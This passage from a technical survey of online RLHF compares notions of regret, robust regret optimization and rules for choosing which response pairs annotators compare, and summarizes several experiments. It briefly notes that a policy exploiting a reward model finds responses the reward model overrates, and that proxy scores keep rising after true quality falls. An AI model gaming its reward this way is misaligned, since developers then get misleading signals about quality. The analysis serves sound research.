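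Cumulative regret is still not the right goal for annotators, because it counts a bad policy in round 10 as heavily as one in the last round. It is a useful sign that the data are relevant, but simple regret remains the measure of success. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, choosing the most uncertain pairs without regard to quality was not the best method, even for annotators.

### When the reward is wrong

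Every conversion so far relies on an assumption behind the regret bound, usually that one of the learner's candidate functions is the true one. Chen and colleagues assume this for their reward functions, and Ye and colleagues for their preference functions. If no candidate fits people's real preferences, the error eventually stops shrinking. Regret can then grow in proportion to $T$, so dividing it by $T$ leaves a shortfall that a longer run does not reduce.

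Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build possible reward errors into the objective. For each prompt, they consider every reward function whose differences from the learned reward add up to at most a budget $\delta$ over all responses. The older approach, distributionally robust optimization, picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues instead pick the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, measured against the best policy for the same reward function. A reward function under which every policy does badly therefore no longer counts against any of them.

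The worst case has a simple form. An adversary who wants to maximize regret can spend the whole budget on making one response better than it looks. If that response is $y$, this raises the best achievable reward by $\delta$ and the policy's own reward by only $\delta\pi(y)$. The worst-case regret is therefore

$$\max_y \big\{\hat r(y) + \delta\,(1 - \pi(y))\big\} - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r],$$

and the adversary picks a response with a high estimated reward that the policy seldom writes. The best defense is to hedge, by giving some probability to close competitors. For the running example, with estimated rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the two approaches lead to these policies:

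| Budget $\delta$ | Lowest worst-case regret: A, B, C | Reward if estimates are right | Highest worst-case reward: A, B, C | Reward if estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.75 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 | 1.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.43, 0.33, 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |

Worst-case reward falls as the probability of the policy's most frequent response rises, whichever response that is, so optimizing it pushes the policy towards an even spread over responses. Worst-case regret still uses the estimated ranking of responses. Wang and colleagues prove that if this ranking is correct, even with the wrong reward values, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret has at least as high a true reward as the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

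If the ranking is wrong at the top, the advantage can disappear. If A's true reward is −2, an error of 4, then at $\delta = 4$ the regret-based policy has a true reward of −0.83 and the more cautious one −0.33. A model that exploits a reward model finds responses that the reward model overrates, so the theorem leaves out the most worrying case. Neither objective refers to the reference policy, so both policies also approach a uniform distribution over all possible responses as $\delta$ grows, which for a language model would be gibberish.

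The practical algorithm avoids this by using only responses from the current model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, adds a bonus to the rewards of those the adversary would be likely to target, and updates the model with standard GRPO. The budget grows with the model's KL divergence from the reference policy, on the theory that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. There is no separate KL penalty.

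Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters using a small reward model, then measured the trained model's true quality with a larger reward model, called the gold reward model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the improvement over the starting model at the point in training where the gold reward was highest, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gold reward | Reward according to the training model |
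|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Robust reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Robust regret beat plain GRPO by 0.16, while robust reward did worse than plain GRPO. The gold model is itself a learned reward model, and Wang and colleagues used it to set the initial budget and tune the other settings. Using the peak gold reward also assumes that the developer can tell when to stop training, which is the validation problem again. A developer with only the training reward model's scores would have kept going, since those scores kept rising after the gold reward had begun to fall.

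Robust regret still assumes that some reward function is right. In the earlier cycle with unequal margins, the Nash policy writes A least often. But if every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first, so at any budget the policy with the lowest worst-case regret writes A at least as often as B or C.

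## Which pair of responses each notion asks for

An algorithm uses what it has learned so far to choose two responses to show. The notions of regret lead to different choices, which are easiest to compare when the algorithm starts from the same knowledge. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and a prompt has three possible responses, E, F and G (unrelated to the earlier responses with these letters). The algorithm knows that E has a reward of 1, F has a reward of either 1.5 or 0, and G has a reward of either 0.8 or −3. The two possible rewards are equally likely for both F and G, and F's reward is independent of G's.

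G can never be the best response, because even its higher value is below E's. Without a KL penalty, the algorithm only needs to learn whether F is better than E to choose the best response.

### What each duel costs

The best response is F if F is good and E otherwise, so its average reward is 1.25. The average rewards of E, F and G are 1, 0.75 and −1.1. The average regret of the duel (E, F) is therefore 1.25 − 0.875 = 0.375. Its weak regret is zero, because one of the two is always the best response. The duel (F, G) has weak regret only when F is worth 0. The weak regret is then 0.2 or 1, depending on G, and it averages 0.3 over all cases.

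| Duel | Average regret | Strong regret | Weak regret | Uncertainty of the win probability | Information about F (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, E | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| E, F | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.093 |
| E, G | 1.3 | 2.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0 |
| F, G | 1.425 | 2.55 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.036 |

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the win probability over the possible values of F and G. The last column shows how much information, in bits, one label gives about F. One bit would be enough to determine whether F is good.

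For a single round, (E, E) has the lowest expected average regret, but showing it teaches the algorithm nothing. Testing F adds 0.125 to that round's expected regret, and the benefit comes only in later rounds. With up to three rounds, showing (E, E) every time has the lowest expected regret. With four, beginning with (E, F) is slightly better. If F loses, the algorithm shows (E, E) from then on. If F wins, the algorithm repeats the duel, and if F wins again, it shows (F, F) in the last two rounds. This plan has an expected regret of 0.993, compared with 1 for showing (E, E) throughout.

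The advantage grows with the number of rounds. Over 100 rounds, always showing (E, E) has an expected regret of 25. An algorithm that shows (E, F) 20 times, then commits to F if F won at least 10 of those duels and to E otherwise, has an expected regret of about 10.

Weak regret favors (E, F) from the first round, and it never gives the algorithm a reason to stop.

### When only the policy counts

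Simple regret measures only the final choice, so the best duel is the one whose label most improves that choice. If F beats E once, the probability that F is good rises from 50% to 70%. F's expected reward becomes 1.05, so the algorithm should switch from E to F. One label on (E, F) therefore lowers the expected simple regret from 0.25 to 0.229. If F beats G once, that probability rises only to 57%, and F's expected reward is 0.85. The algorithm should still choose E, so one label on (F, G) has no effect on simple regret.

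With a KL penalty, G becomes relevant, because the regularized optimal policy gives every response some probability. Whether a duel with G wastes a label then depends on $\beta$. Suppose that the reference policy writes E, F and G equally often. At $\beta = 0.1$, knowing F's value exactly would raise the expected regularized score by 0.242, while knowing G's would raise it by only 0.006. At $\beta = 1$, knowing F's value would raise the score by 0.067 and knowing G's by 0.128. The optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ would write G about 32% of the time if G were worth 0.8, and about 1% if it were worth −3.

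Greedy sampling draws the second response in each comparison from the reference policy, so here a third of its comparisons show the same response twice, a third include G, and a third are (E, F). At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's regularized suboptimality is 0.246 regardless of which second response is drawn.

A reference policy that nearly always writes G is a much worse partner. Suppose G is worth −3 and the algorithm knows it. F then beats G 98.9% of the time if F is good and 95.3% if it is not, so one label gives 0.009 bits about F, about a tenth of what a label on (E, F) gives. In the lower bound by Li and Yan, the same problem lasts for exponentially many rounds. The problem is hard to see in preference regret against this partner, because a policy that always writes E has an expected preference regret of only 0.0035 per round, compared with 0.061 against a partner that writes E.

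For the duality gap, it matters which opponent could beat a policy that always writes E. F wins 62% of duels against E if F is good, while G never wins more than 45%, which favors the duel (E, F). The case for this duel is even stronger when no hidden reward explains the preferences, because F's results against G then give no information about how F would do against E.

### From notions to query rules

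Several practical rules approximate these choices without planning ahead. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a common one, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), which picks a response that could still be the best and pairs it with the opponent most likely to beat it under optimistic estimates. CoLSTIM, by Bengs and colleagues, picks its second response in the same way. In the example, F has the best optimistic chance against E, 62%, so the algorithm compares E with F. If CoLSTIM's optimistic estimate for F falls below 50%, E's strongest remaining opponent is E itself, so CoLSTIM shows (E, E), as average regret requires.

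Thompson sampling is an alternative that draws one reward function at random from those that fit the labels, giving more weight to likelier ones, and picks the best response under it. Double Thompson sampling picks both responses this way, redrawing the reward function for the second until the two responses differ. Under any reward function in the example, the best response is E or F, so the pair is always (E, F).

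Pure exploration instead picks (F, G), the pair with the most uncertain win probability. The label on (F, G) gives 0.30 bits of information about F and G together, compared with 0.09 for the label on (E, F), but only 0.036 of the 0.30 bits are about F. Once the algorithm has learned that G is worth −3, (E, F) becomes the most uncertain pair, so the algorithm picks it next. For a language model, however, each new prompt can bring new responses like G.

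Liu and colleagues combine the two ideas in a rule that picks the first response by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the response whose duel against it has the most uncertain outcome. In the example, the second response is always G, because G's duels are more uncertain than the duel between E and F. Half the duels are then (E, G), whose labels give no information about F, and the other half are (F, G).

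| Notion | Query rule | Pair | Expected cost of the round | What the label reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret, one round | Lowest expected regret | E, E | 0.25 | Nothing |
| Average regret, many rounds | Toughest opponent, or double Thompson sampling | E, F | 0.375 | Whether F is better than E |
| Weak regret | Keep the favorite, test a challenger | E, F | 0 | Whether F is better than E |
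| Simple regret | Label that most improves the final choice | E, F | None for the duel | Whether F is better than E |
| Simple regret | Most uncertain pair | F, G | None for the duel | Mostly G's value |
| Simple regret | Thompson draw plus most uncertain partner | E, G or F, G | None for the duel | Mostly G's value |
| KL-regularized suboptimality, $\beta = 0.1$ | One response from the policy, one from an even reference policy | E, F in a third of duels | 0.246 | Often nothing about F |
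| Preference regret against G | One response from the policy, one from the fixed partner | E, G | 0.031 | Nothing about F |
| Duality gap | Explorer that seeks poorly covered opponents (Nan and colleagues) | E with F or G | 0.061 | How a neglected opponent does |

The last two costs are for a policy that always writes E, and they exclude any KL penalty. The three rules listed for simple regret share a goal but lead to different pairs, so the notion alone does not determine which pairs people see.

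### Three rules on a summarization task

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested double Thompson sampling, their combined rule and pure exploration on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained to summarize Reddit posts. For each post, the model wrote 20 candidate summaries, and the rule under test picked two for a judge to compare. They used a training budget of 50,000 comparisons and repeated each run with three random seeds.

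The judge was a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which always chose the summary it scored higher. To estimate uncertainty, Liu and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the same labels, each from a different starting point. The networks shared a frozen language model with 0.4 billion parameters. Where their predicted rewards differed widely, the algorithm treated the reward as uncertain. Liu and colleagues then trained the summarizer on each labeled pair with DPO.

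Liu and colleagues measured two win rates, one for the summaries shown to the judge during training and one for the latest model's summaries of held-out posts. The first measures quality for live users, and the second measures what matters to a developer who pays annotators.

| Rule | Summaries shown during training | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| Thompson draw plus most uncertain partner | Middle | Best |
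| Most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

Double Thompson sampling did best on the summaries shown because it aims to pick two good responses for every duel, but its trained policy improved more slowly than the others. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because its two responses are often similar in quality, which makes the label less informative and the DPO update smaller.

The most uncertain pair avoids that problem but ignores quality, so both summaries may be bad. Learning which one is worse teaches the model little about what a good summary looks like. The combined rule picks one response that could be the best, so each label concerns a response the policy might write, and picks the other to make the outcome informative.

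Liu and colleagues tested a version of the most-uncertain-pair rule that uses uncertainty in the reward difference instead of the win probability, and it also works against pure exploration. In the example, the standard deviation of the reward difference is 0.75 for (E, F) and 2.04 for (F, G), so (F, G) is 2.7 times as uncertain as (E, F) by this measure, compared with 1.5 times by win probability. Without the sigmoid, the rule favors very bad responses more strongly.

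The combined rule did well even though it would waste every duel in the E, F, G example on a partner that cannot be best. One likely reason is that the 20 candidates came from the current policy, which had already learned to summarize and kept improving, so probably few of them were as bad as G at its worst.

Another reason is that each label in this experiment trained both the reward model and, directly through DPO, the policy. The E, F, G calculation covers only the label's value to the reward model. For training the policy, a clear difference in quality can help even if the algorithm's estimates already favored the better response. If human labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a label on (E, F) favors the worse response 32% of the time, compared with 18% for (F, G). A DPO update from (F, G) is therefore less likely to push the policy in the wrong direction.

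The judge in this experiment had no such noise, so the result is limited evidence about people. Liu and colleagues also ran a test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but it compared complete training methods, not the three query rules. One rival method, APL, had clearly outperformed plain online DPO when the reward model was the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, APL improved quickly at first and then fell behind. The ranking of query rules could also change with the judge.

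### Tests with other candidates and judges

Earlier the same year, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had found a different order. Its algorithm drew 100 candidates for each prompt from Google's Gemini Nano and chose two for a simulated judge. Choosing the most uncertain pair worked very well at first but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this rule keeps refining estimates for responses that earlier labels have already shown to be poor, which is the problem with G.

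That test resembles the E, F, G example in two ways. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only the reward model, so Gemini Nano kept producing bad candidates throughout. In the final evaluation, the reward model picked the best of 100 new responses, so its accuracy mattered mainly among the best responses. Because the labeled pairs were not used to train a policy, pairs with a wide gap in quality lost one of their advantages.

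Two larger studies in 2026 addressed the same question. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. They used a rule to choose two responses per prompt, and another language model scored each one from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They then used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

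The table shows the average scores of the preferred and rejected responses and the gains from training. The policy's gain is its mean improvement on four public tests. The reward model's gain is its improvement on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward model recognizes better answers. Both gains are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain of the policy | Gain of the reward model |
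|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Probable best and probable worst (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible win probability (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair gave the lowest-quality preferred responses. Melikidze and colleagues found that this rule favored small, older models, whose answers were erratic and therefore hard to predict. These answers resemble G. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but usually compared two of them, and the policy learned little. Both rules produced worse policies than choosing pairs at random.

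The two best rules in the table, both designed by Melikidze and colleagues, deliberately pair a strong response with a weak one. In the E, F, G example, DeltaUCB would choose (F, G), because a good F would beat a bad G 98.9% of the time. In a regret analysis, that duel is a bad choice because it adds a lot of regret and is nearly useless for choosing between E and F. Yet such pairs trained the best policies in the table, which suggests that with DPO the quality gap between the two responses matters more than how much the label reveals about the best response.

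The advantage depends partly on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better than with DPO, though only with large datasets. The test also collected all the data before training the policy, so the candidates never improved. A large part of the gains is in chat quality, as measured by an AI judge.

The second study, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), from Google DeepMind, supports choosing the most uncertain pair. Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated it after every 64 comparisons. The current policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm picked the two whose win probability varied most across 100 small reward networks. For a prompt asking whether a text expressed positive or negative sentiment, the most uncertain pair was "positive" and "Neutral",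 and the least uncertain was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the trained policy matched one that had learned offline from 200,000. Part of this gain came from updating the policy throughout training, and part came from how the pair was chosen, since a similar online method that picked two of the 16 responses at random did worse. Asghari and colleagues did not test Thompson sampling, and their judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

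| Test | Source of the candidates | What learned from the labels | Result for the most uncertain pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Fixed model | Reward model only | Good early, then far behind double Thompson sampling |
| Liu and colleagues | Current policy | Reward model and policy | Better than double Thompson sampling, worse than the combined rule |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 fixed models | Reward model, then a policy after collection | Worse than random for the policy |
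| Asghari and colleagues | Current policy | Reward model, which trained the policy | Better than random |

Pure exploration did well in the two tests where the candidates came from an improving policy, but it eventually did badly when they came from fixed models. This fits the E, F, G example, since responses like G become rarer as the policy improves. However, the tests also differ in model size, judge and training method, and nobody has varied the source of the candidates alone. Neither 2026 study included the combined rule, so the evidence for its advantage comes from a single experiment with a small model.

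All four tests used simulated judges. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used real human comparisons of summaries and found no significant improvement from either Thompson sampling or choosing the most uncertain pairs. In a synthetic test, its uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to the reward model's actual errors, and none of these rules can work well without reliable estimates. The models are several years old, but the result suggests that gains with simulated judges may not carry over to people.

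### Keeping the uncertainty and dropping G

The combined rule wastes labels on G because quality affects only its choice of the first response. One remedy is to choose the most uncertain partner from the responses that could still be the best. In the example, only E and F could be, so the rule would always choose (E, F).

That remedy would improve the choice between E and F, but it would also remove the wide quality gaps that helped DPO in the test by Melikidze and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues avoid this conflict by training the reward model and the policy on different pairs. The judge labels the most uncertain pair, which trains the reward model. The policy then trains mostly on pairs the judge never sees, which combine the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. In the example, an algorithm of this kind could ask people about (E, F) and still use (E, G) to teach the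 policy to avoid G.
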